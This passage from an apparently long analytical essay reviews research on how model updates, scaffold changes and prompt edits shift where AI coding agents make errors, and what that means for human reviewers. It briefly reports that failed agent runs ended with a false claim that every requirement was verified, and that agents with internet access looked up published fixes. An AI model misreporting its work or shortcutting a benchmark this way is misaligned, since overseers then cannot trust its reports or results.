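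These participants saw failures unusually often. The AI was wrong half the time, so each person saw about 25 errors in a session that typically took nine minutes. The time-zone reviewer would need 51 working days to learn of 25 errors of any kind, and with the better model about 256 working days, or roughly a year. The cue was also very strong, because someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. The experiment shows how fast people can learn in good conditions, and a reviewer's conditions are much worse.

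Reviewers may also respond too weakly to the failures they do see. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with help from a simulated AI. Each task had ten trials, and after each trial participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers compared every change in these estimates with the change given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

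How much a person should change their estimate after a failure depends on how firmly they hold it. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier cases, eight right and two wrong. A new failure makes it eight right out of 11, so the estimate should fall to about 73%. Biswas and colleagues found that people moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would leave the estimate at about 76%. A reviewer who adjusted this slowly, with nine time-zone failures to learn from, would spend much of the time before the next version with an inaccurate estimate.

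The participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures, but someone whose opinion of it was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. In real systems, an AI that is good at one task may also be good at another, so some carry-over could be sensible. It would still make a cue harder to learn, because the reviewer has to form separate opinions of time-zone patches and other patches, and good work on the other patches would improve their opinion of the time-zone ones.

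In all the AI experiments described so far in which people learned, they received immediate feedback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests people may learn little from practice without it. In each of 160 rounds, 377 people estimated whether the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. They apparently did not see the person's true age before the next photograph. The AI was right 76% of the time and did not change.

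The participants' first estimates were right 62% of the time and their revised ones 66%, so they would have done better by following the AI every time. Neither figure showed a clear trend over the 160 rounds. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made no significant difference to their accuracy. Kovach and colleagues did not set out to test feedback and had no comparison group that received it, so other features of the task could explain the lack of progress. But the result fits the formula, in which a reviewer who never finds out which outputs were right has no cases to learn from, no matter how many outputs they read or how long the version lasts.

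## How far errors move when the model is replaced

If a new version made its errors in the same places as the old one, reviewers could keep what they had learned, and it would matter much less how long each version lasted. Researchers check this by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results case by case. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a 3-point rise could mean that the update fixed 3% of cases and broke none, or that it fixed 10% and broke 7%.

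### Counting new errors

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term *negative flip* for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Their example is photo software that improves on average after an update but makes new mistakes on a user's old photos. A *positive flip* is an old error that the new version corrects.

The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old version got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, instead count the cases that survive. Their *compatibility score* is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Each of those cases is either still right or now wrong, so the two shares add up to one:

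*compatibility score = 1 − negative flip rate*

Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 patches right, and a new version gets 930 right with a negative flip rate of 4%. The new version then gets 36 patches wrong that the old version got right (4% of 900). It makes 70 errors in total, so the other 34 are left over from the old version. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, but about half of the remaining errors are new.

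Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, call the share of a new system's errors that the old system did not make the *negative flip impact*. They measured it in software that turns requests to a voice assistant into commands. Switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by 1.3 points, from about 86% to 87%, but a quarter of the updated system's errors were new.

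Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all cases, which would make the rate in the patch example 3.6% instead of 4%. The two rates are similar when the old version is usually right but very different when it is often wrong.

Errors can move even when the model's design stays the same. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers with the same design and training data that started from different random numbers. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, the second classifier would misclassify 6.6% of the images that the first got right.

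A negative flip rate is easier to interpret when compared with what chance would produce. If the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's, it would be wrong on 7% of the 900 patches that the old version got right, matching its overall error rate. That would be 63 patches. The actual number in the example was 36, or 57% of 63. Yan and colleagues call this ratio the *relative* negative flip rate. It is zero when an update breaks nothing and 100% when the two versions' errors are unrelated. When they retrained one image classifier from a different random start, the ratio was 30%.

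### Flips between released language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips between successive releases of language models. Their main comparison covers five updates: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. Anyone can download these models, which are small by current standards, and none of them used an explicit reasoning phase before answering. Each model answered every question once, with randomness switched off.

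The six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cover multiple-choice questions, mathematics and short programming tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest figures across the five updates.

| Benchmark | Task | Correct answers from the old version | Negative flips | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 826–1,245 | 217–365 | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, advanced science | 126–147 | 38–61 | 29–47% |
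| GSM8K | School mathematics | 559–1,196 | 31–132 | 3–24% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 449–3,437 | 115–248 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 43–125 | 10–17 | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 121–296 | 17–40 | 10–14% |

The change in overall accuracy poorly predicted how many of the old version's correct answers an update would turn into errors. On MMLU-Pro, the Gemma update raised accuracy by 14 points, but the new version got 25% of the questions the old one had answered correctly wrong. The Llama update lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the corresponding share was 29%. On MATH, Mistral's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved.

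The lowest rate in the table is for Qwen 2.5 and 3 on GSM8K, where the new version got 31 of the 1,196 questions that the old version had answered correctly wrong, or 2.6%. Those 31 were roughly two-fifths of the new version's errors, because it made so few. Negative flips have to become rarer as models improve, since a model that is wrong 6% of the time can't have negative flips in more than 6% of cases. But they can still make up a large part of the errors that remain for a reviewer to find.

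Some of the flips on the multiple-choice tests were probably due to luck. The old models were right on only 28% to 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so their correct answers must have included many guesses, and a new version is not especially likely to repeat a lucky guess. Even so, by Yan and colleagues' ratio, the MMLU-Pro updates produced only 40% to 52% of the flips expected if the old and new models' errors were unrelated.

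Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each and counted only changes too large to be random variation. The study covered two of the updates that Sheng and Lu examined. Llama 3.1 was reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 was reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 15.3% and reliably worse on 12.7%. The overall gains were only 1.6 and 2.8 points because much larger changes in both directions mostly cancelled out.

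Cacioli also checked how well comparing single answers would have found the changes in the Llama update. This method missed 42% of the questions where performance had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable. Counts like Sheng and Lu's therefore give a reasonable idea of how much an update moves errors overall, but are less dependable for identifying which questions it affects.

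### Whether old weak spots predict new errors

A reviewer who knows where the old version was shaky might expect the new version to make errors in the same places. Sheng and Lu tested something close to this. They recorded the old version's confidence in each answer it got right, then checked whether the low-confidence answers were the ones the new version got wrong. On multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For mathematics and programs, it was based on the average probability of each piece of text the model wrote.

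They report the result as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the old version was less confident in a randomly chosen answer that flipped than in a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A value of 1 means that low confidence separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, the old version tended to be more confident in the answers that flipped.

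On MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.84, so low confidence was a fairly good warning of errors. It was lower in mathematics, ranging from 0.54 to 0.68 on GSM8K and from 0.55 to 0.70 on MATH. On HumanEval it was close to chance, ranging from 0.44 to 0.64.

Suppose a reviewer has time to recheck a fifth of the old version's correct answers and picks those in which it was least confident. With an AUROC of 0.8, the reviewer would find about 46% of the flips. With an AUROC of 0.55, they would find about 24%, hardly more than the 20% expected from picking at random. A code reviewer who rechecked only these answers would therefore miss most of the new errors. These estimates assume that the confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, with flip rates of 28% and 18%, which are typical of MMLU-Pro and HumanEval.

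The HumanEval result is uncertain because each update had only 10 to 17 flips. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and all include 0.5, so low confidence could be a somewhat better or worse guide than it appears. On MBPP, the other programming test, the AUROC was 0.59 to 0.70 for four of the five updates and 0.48 for the fifth. Old weak spots are therefore better described as an unreliable guide to new errors in code than as no guide at all.

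Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the difference comes from the form of the answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so one confidence score captures most of what matters. A program can read fluently but fail because of one wrong line, which the average confidence over the whole text may hide. Lucky guesses could also contribute. A guess is likely to be low in confidence and easy to flip, and guessing works much better on a multiple-choice test than on a programming task.

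These figures cover only answers that the old version got right, and a reviewer may not know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included all the answers, the AUROC on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.53 and 0.59, because many low-confidence answers had been wrong to begin with and an answer that was already wrong can't become a negative flip. The drop matters less to a reviewer than it might seem, because a reviewer wants to catch old errors as well as new ones, and checking low-confidence answers can find both.

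Model confidence is also only a stand-in for what a reviewer knows. Sheng and Lu chose downloadable models because they needed access to the models' internal calculations, which reviewers of commercial systems normally don't have. A reviewer's sense of a weak spot comes from seeing past failures and is usually about a kind of task, such as patches that touch time zones. No one has tested whether this knowledge predicts flips better or worse than confidence.

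The new version's confidence was often a better predictor. On HumanEval, it had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.81, higher than the old version's confidence for every update. On MMLU-Pro, it reached 0.82 to 0.85. Sheng and Lu also tried measures that compare the two versions, including how much more probability the new version assigned to its own answer than the old version did. Adding this measure to the new version's confidence improved predictions for three or four of the five updates on MATH and HumanEval, and for four on MBPP. But it sometimes made predictions worse, and combining several measures rarely beat the best single one.

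A larger jump in ability can reverse the relationship. Sheng and Lu separately examined the update from Llama 2 to the much stronger Llama 3. On MMLU-Pro the AUROC was 0.30, so Llama 3's new errors tended to fall on answers in which Llama 2 had been relatively confident. A reviewer who concentrated on Llama 2's low-confidence answers would have tended to miss them. This estimate is less precise than the others because Llama 2 had fewer correct answers that could become errors.

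### Flips in recent commercial models

Yu and colleagues included much newer systems, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their models graded passages from 0 to 3 on relevance to a search query. They call a negative flip a "regression", meaning a passage where the old version matched the human grade exactly and the new version did not. This is a strict standard, because a model that gives a 2 where the human gave a 3 counts as wrong.

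The models used two prompts. UMBRELA describes the steps to take and has the model grade the passage directly. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers a fixed set of questions, then converts those ratings into a grade.

With UMBRELA, the regression rates that Yu and colleagues discuss range from 2.3%, between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, to 28.0%, between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. The paper describes some of these rates, including the 28.0%, as shares of the judgments that the older model got right, but given its accuracy figures, they must be shares of all judgments.

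GPT-4o Mini was right 56% of the time on one set of passages and 60% on the other. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was 20 points lower on the first set and 22 points lower on the second. If GPT-5 Mini had got 28.0% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments wrong, accuracy could have fallen by at most 17 points, even if GPT-5 Mini had corrected none of the older model's errors. The numbers fit if 28.0% is a share of all judgments, with GPT-5 Mini getting 28% wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right and correcting about 7%.

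The Llama figures confirm this. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of judgments and fixed 21.8%, which are the ones that moving back would break. Accuracy should therefore have risen by 15.1 points. The published rates combine two sets of passages, and accuracy rose by 13 points on one and 17 on the other.

The table converts the published rates into negative flip rates, the share of the older version's correct judgments that the newer version got wrong. Most results are ranges because the older version's accuracy differed between the two sets.

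| Update | Prompt | Published rate | Older version's accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 2.3% | 45–52% | 4–5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 4.8% | 43–44% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | UMBRELA | 5.7% | 47–59% | 10–12% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | UMBRELA | 6.7% | 23–24% | 28–29% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | UMBRELA | 22.6% | 58–59% | 38–39% |
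| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 28.0% | 56–60% | 46–50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 11.5% | 45–53% | 22–26% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 11.5% | 39–50% | 23–30% |

Measuring flips from right to wrong as a share of the old model's correct judgments makes the largest difference for Llama. The update flipped only 6.7% of all judgments, but Llama 3 was right so rarely that this was more than a quarter of its correct ones. GPT-5 Mini got wrong almost half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right. By Yan and colleagues' ratio, the GPT update produced about 77% of the flips expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, compared with about 9% for the update from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash.

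The Gemini result is encouraging for reviewers because those two versions came out only 20 days apart. Frequent releases may make less of a reviewer's knowledge outdated if each one changes little. But the result comes from a single model family, and Yu and colleagues found that the rates fell gradually over the 3.5 to 3.8 releases, so the last step is the most favourable example.

Some of that 2.3% could also be due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on one set of passages, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. But their own results show that accuracy can stay similar while many individual judgments change, and they do not report how many judgments differed between the repeated runs.

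The prompt affected how many judgments flipped, but not in a consistent direction. From Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash, EXAM had more than twice as many regressions as UMBRELA, but from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini it had fewer than half as many. Yu and colleagues suspect that EXAM's many steps give a small change in the model more chances to alter the final grade, but that its explicit questions help a badly disrupted model grade correctly.

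The kinds of error also differed between UMBRELA and EXAM. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two versions' reasoning in thousands of regressions from the Gemini Flash line and name the main fault in each. With UMBRELA, the most common fault was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail (31% of regressions), followed by applying the criteria too strictly (14%). With EXAM, the new version most often graded a slightly relevant passage as completely irrelevant (33%). In another 18%, its reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted that reasoning.

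A person could spot that last fault by comparing the grade with the reasoning, without knowing the model's history. But it accounted for only 0.6% of regressions with UMBRELA, so a reviewer who had learned to look for it with the other prompt would gain almost nothing by looking for it there. The percentages are approximate, because one of the models under study classified the faults and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand.

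### Flipped cases and changed cues

Neither Sheng and Lu nor Yu and colleagues studied people checking the output, and the number of flips alone cannot show how an update affects a reviewer. Reviewers rarely see the same patch twice, so they rely on cues that a patch is risky. An update can flip many individual cases without changing which kinds of patch are risky, and it can also make a cue useless without causing any negative flips.

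Suppose the reviewer in the time-zone example reads only the 100 time-zone patches closely and finds every error in them. The table shows how this reviewer would fare after three different updates if each version wrote patches for the same 1,000 tasks.

| | Before the update | Errors move but stay in proportion | Time-zone errors mostly fixed | Errors move to currency code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
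| Wrong patches | 65 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| Negative flips | – | 52 | 0 | 30 |
| Negative flip rate | – | 5.6% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Error rate in time-zone patches | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate in other patches | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 45 | 45 | 45 | 60 |

If the errors move but stay in proportion, the new version breaks 16 time-zone patches and 36 others, and fixes the same number of each. Four-fifths of its errors are new, but time-zone patches are still four times as likely to be wrong as the rest. The reviewer's habit works exactly as well as before, even though this update has the highest negative flip rate of the three.

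If the new version fixes 15 of the 20 time-zone errors and changes nothing else, it has a perfect compatibility score. But time-zone patches are now no more likely to be wrong than any others, so the cue is worthless. The reviewer misses no more errors than before, but still spends all their reading time on time-zone patches.

The most harmful update moves errors into code that the reviewer skims. Suppose 100 of the other patches handle currencies, and the old version got 5 of them wrong. The new version gets 30 more of the currency patches wrong, but fixes 15 time-zone errors and 15 errors elsewhere. Overall accuracy stays the same, and the update causes fewer negative flips than when the errors stayed in proportion, but the reviewer now misses 60 errors instead of 45.

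To separate harmful flips from the rest, Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a particular user if it introduces no errors in cases where the old version was right and the user trusted it. In their invented example, a doctor has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces the AI with one that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new one makes errors on elderly patients, so the doctor may make worse decisions about some of them. The update could be harmless to a doctor who always double-checks predictions about elderly patients.

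Real updates sometimes change the error rate on a whole category of inputs. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, replaced a small version of BERT, an early language model, with a larger one that was slightly more accurate on standard tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They then tested both models on 500 sentence pairs in each of ten categories. When the sentences differed only by a synonym, the error rate rose from 0% to 42%. In one category that swapped active and passive sentences, it rose from 0.1% to at least 90%.

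A reviewer who had learned to trust the old model in those categories would often have been wrong to trust the new one. But the researchers built the sentences from templates, and the models tended to get either nearly all or nearly none of a category right. Retraining the larger model from different random starts also gave widely varying results. Changes this extreme are probably less common in current systems and on more varied work.

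Cacioli found milder shifts between subjects. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 both improved on their predecessors, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in economics and psychology. Llama 3.1 also improved in law but got worse in physics, while the opposite happened with Qwen 3. Someone who checked answers from both model families could not have applied the same simple rule about physics or law to both updates. Changes on individual questions were also only weakly correlated between the two families, at 0.11.

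Over longer periods, models can stop failing in some categories. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated method that searches for a model's failures and groups similar ones. The method found 16 groups of failures in GPT-3.5 and only 5 in GPT-5.2, and the average error rate on its tests fell from 75% to 29%. Many of the warning signs a reviewer learned from GPT-3.5 would have stopped being useful by GPT-5.2 because the model no longer failed in those ways. But the comparison spans several generations of models, so it does not show how many categories models stop failing in during the roughly two months between typical releases.

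## Changes in scaffold and prompt, and plain chance

A system can also start making different errors while the model stays the same. A company may update the scaffold or reword the prompt, or the system may by chance fail today at a task it managed yesterday. A reviewer can't easily tell these causes apart, because in each case a kind of patch that used to be fine is now sometimes wrong.

To separate the effects of scaffold and prompt changes from chance, researchers do a *rerun*, in which they run the same model on the same tasks again without changing the scaffold, the prompt or anything else. The *flip rate* is the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. If a new scaffold flips no more tasks than a rerun does, the flips are no evidence that the scaffold made a difference.

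### How a scaffold shapes failures

A coding agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of the work so far, the model returns a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model marks the task finished or the run reaches a limit. Several parts of this loop can cause failures of their own.

The record has to fit into the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can read at once. Many scaffolds compress the older parts when the window fills up, but a simple one called mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so a long run stops. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used it to run the model Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard programming tasks, and 11 of the runs ended this way. With Claude Code and OpenCode, two scaffolds that compress the record, at most one did.

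Scaffolds also limit the length of a single response. When a response reached this limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In a larger set of 447 tasks, 34 of OpenCode's runs with the same model ended at the limit. All but one of these runs failed, and 32 left the code unchanged. Claude Code's responses reached its limit in 52 runs, but only one of those runs ended there.

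Tools can matter just as much. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by the model Kimi K3 to move some text in an image. In both, the model issued a command that left the image editor waiting indefinitely for input. One scaffold, PI, had no time limit for commands, so the run idled until the 40-minute deadline and produced nothing. Another, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout. The model then found its mistake and passed, partly because the stalled command had already saved the image.

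Scaffolds also have different rules for ending a run. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs in Li and colleagues' study, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. openJiuwen asks the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes, but such checks can miss failures. Li and colleagues read the 45 runs that Kimi K3 failed on one benchmark and found that 35 had ended with a report that every requirement had been verified.

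The same model could therefore produce an empty patch in one scaffold and a confidently worded but wrong report in another. A reviewer needs no experience to reject an empty patch, but could easily accept the report.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source scaffolds up to February 2026. Four of them (Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Codex and OpenCode) averaged 10 to 18 releases a week, and OpenHands CLI averaged 1.5. Most coding agents of this type update automatically or press users to update.

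Ordinary users probably see fewer changes than this, because the counts appear to include test builds. Qwen Code had 288 releases in about 29 weeks, but only about 43 were stable versions, or about 1.5 a week. Even at that rate, a reviewer's scaffold would change about 13 times in the roughly two months that a typical model version lasts.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code with the same model. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs in open-source software. The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend across releases.

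Much of that range was probably luck. The two identical runs disagreed on 12.3% of outcomes. With that much randomness, 35 equally good releases would typically spread over about 10 percentage points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some releases probably did differ in quality. Still, a reviewer who noticed a bad week would have had little reason to blame the latest update.

The releases differed more in how often they produced any patch, from 52% of tasks to 94%. If two releases both solved 30.5% of tasks, but one produced patches for 52% and the other for 94%, about 41% of the first release's patches would be wrong, compared with 68% of the second's. A reviewer who switched from the first to the second would see many more wrong patches, even though the second was no worse at fixing bugs.

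### Scaffold swaps compared with reruns

Liu and Han ran the most direct test of whether changing the scaffold changes errors more than chance does. They tested seven models, from small downloadable ones to Claude Opus 5.5, in the scaffolds Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The main test used the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, 445 of which could be scored. The agents had no internet access because, in earlier runs with access, agents had looked up the published fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts.

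The table shows how many outcomes differed between two runs. It gives the median over all pairs of runs for the hard tasks, and the range for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the other tasks, because it was the only model that ran twice in every scaffold on those.

| What changed between the runs | 45 hard tasks | 445 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rerun) | 13.3% | 6.3–7.6% |
| The scaffold | 13.3% | 6.9–7.8% |
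| The model | 25.6% | – |

Changing the scaffold flipped about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup. Changing the model flipped about twice as many, but most of these changes were between different companies' models, and some of the models were far stronger than others. Switching to a new version of the same model might flip fewer.

Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold was good at particular tasks. If so, when only one of two scaffolds solved a task in the first run, the same one should be the only one to solve it in the second. With two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which only one of a pair of scaffolds solved a task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and the other one the second time in 7, about what chance would give. When they compared the two models instead, it was the same model both times in 10 of 15 cases. That is some evidence of real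 differences between the models, but a split like this could easily be luck.

The agents' behaviour followed the same pattern. Liu and Han compared the sets of files edited in two runs and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after a scaffold swap and 0.74 after a model swap. So the same model usually edited similar sets of files, whichever scaffold it used.

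These results are reassuring for a reviewer whose scaffold changes, but flip rates are not sensitive enough to show that every cue survives. Suppose a task has a chance *p* of passing before a change and *q* after it, and the runs are independent. The expected flip rate between a run before and a run after is

*p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The first two terms on the right are the average of the old and new rerun flip rates. The change itself adds only the last term, which is small unless the chance of passing moves a lot. For example, the earlier update made the time-zone cue worthless by cutting the error rate of time-zone patches from 20% to 5%. If every such patch has the same chance of being wrong, the update adds only 0.15², or about 2 percentage points, to their flip rate. Since they are a tenth of all patches, the overall flip rate rises by about 0.2 points,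 which is too little to detect with 45 tasks or even 445.

Some pairings of model and scaffold differed clearly. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on the larger set of tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two scaffolds, apparently because of its limit on response length. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase could be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did better than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. It solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the 445 other tasks, the two scaffolds were less than 2 percentage points apart. A reviewer who had learned that OpenCode tends to leave work unfinished with one model could not assume the same of the next.

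An old scaffold made little difference to a strong model. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in a recent one. Liu and Han compared the old release with three runs of the new one and found that 12 of 135 outcomes differed. When they compared those three runs with each other, 6 of 135 differed. Outcomes may therefore have changed slightly more between releases than between reruns, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

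### When the scaffold matters more

A scaffold can have a large effect when its limits hinder the model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one scaffold. One kept the full record of the work and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened older results as the window filled, left the newest four intact, and warned the model when it repeated a failing command.

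With a small window of about 20,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the model Qwen3.6 solved 43 of 169 tasks with the full record and 72 with the shortened one. Three other models solved between 9 and 31 more tasks with the shortened record. The shortened record gave Qwen3.6 no advantage with a window of about 262,000 tokens, where it solved 102 tasks with the full record and 101 with the shortened one.

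Lewis ran each task only once per setting and so could not measure chance directly. But with the small window, 34 tasks passed only with the shortened record and 5 only with the full one, too lopsided a split to be chance. With the large window the split was 9 to 10, and the flip rate was 11%, close to what Liu and Han found for reruns. Reviewers can therefore expect this kind of shift mainly when an agent has little room for its task, as when a company runs a small model on its own computers.

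Li and colleagues found large differences on longer tasks, even with some of the strongest models. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, with up to eight hours for each, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and only 19 in PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands. They counted one run per task, so GPT-6 Astra's 7-task gap could be partly luck, but Claude Opus 5's 17-task gap is much larger than a rerun would normally produce. Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to hit a timeout or a stopping rule, which may be why these results differ so much from Liu and Han's.

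### The same pass rate with different failures

A scaffold can also change how an agent fails without changing how often it fails. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and even the largest gap could have been due to chance. The table shows how the failed runs ended.

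| Scaffold | Model | Stopped without a solution | Wrong but plausible | Out of time | Out of turns | Hung or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

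Vats and Golev argue that each scaffold has its own "fingerprint" that stays the same across models. In their account, Goose stops when it is stuck, OpenHands accepts plausible but wrong solutions or runs out of turns, and OpenCode runs out of time. The table supports this only partly. OpenCode's most common failure was the same as Goose's, and it could not run out of turns because it had no turn limit. With MiniMax, Goose ran out of turns more often than OpenHands did.

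The clearest difference, and the one that matters most to a reviewer, is in the number of plausible wrong solutions. OpenHands produced 14 in 100 runs, while the other two scaffolds produced none in 200. If the classification is right, a reviewer could safely accept whatever Goose presented as finished. After a switch to OpenHands, almost a quarter of the finished solutions would be wrong, even though the model and its pass rate were about the same. But these results come from 50 tasks with no reruns, so it isn't clear how stable the pattern is.

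Pass rates can stay level because many tasks are too hard for the model in any scaffold, and the scaffold affects only what the failure looks like. Liu and Han's results fit this explanation. Of the 11 hard tasks on which mini-SWE-agent ran out of context, the other two scaffolds also failed 8, even though they had enough room to finish. A reviewer would have seen an abandoned job from mini-SWE-agent and probably a finished but faulty patch from the others.

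### Changes in the prompt

Early language models were very sensitive to the wording and layout of a prompt. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues measured how much performance varied when they changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this early work, describes a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2, a model from 2023. If current systems were still this sensitive, any small edit to a system prompt could make what a reviewer had learned less reliable.

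But some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 different prompts. Under standard automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Gemma 2 had mostly been giving the same answers in forms that the automatic scoring didn't recognise.

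Individual answers can change even when overall accuracy stays steady, as happened with model updates. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers that 12 prompts produced for 300 questions. The answers were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and mixed on the other 27%. Hua and colleagues treat this as evidence of stability, which is reasonable because each question had 12 chances to produce a different result. Their agreement statistic implies that any two of the prompts disagreed on at most about 9% of the questions, so rewording a prompt once would change the result on far fewer than 27% of them.

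More recent models are still somewhat sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning and measured how far accuracy fell with the most harmful variant of each type of change, averaged over six benchmarks. Typing errors and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6 points and GPT-5's by about 9. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's accuracy by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by nearly 6. GPT-5 was using its minimal reasoning setting, so it might have lost less accuracy with more reasoning.

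Romanou and colleagues also divided the variation in each model's results into a part due to some questions being consistently harder than others and a part due to the model getting the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. Wording accounted for more than 25% of the variation in these two models. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a 25% share would mean that two wordings give different results on about 4.5% of questions. This is an upper estimate of the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version once and some of the differences would have appeared in a rerun of the same wording.

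These studies cover changes that keep the meaning of a question the same, whereas companies usually edit a system prompt to change the model's behaviour. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how much such edits change which errors the model makes. For example, a single instruction telling a coding agent to store all times in one standard time zone could remove most of its time-zone errors, and the reviewer's cue with them.

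### What chance does to a reviewer's knowledge

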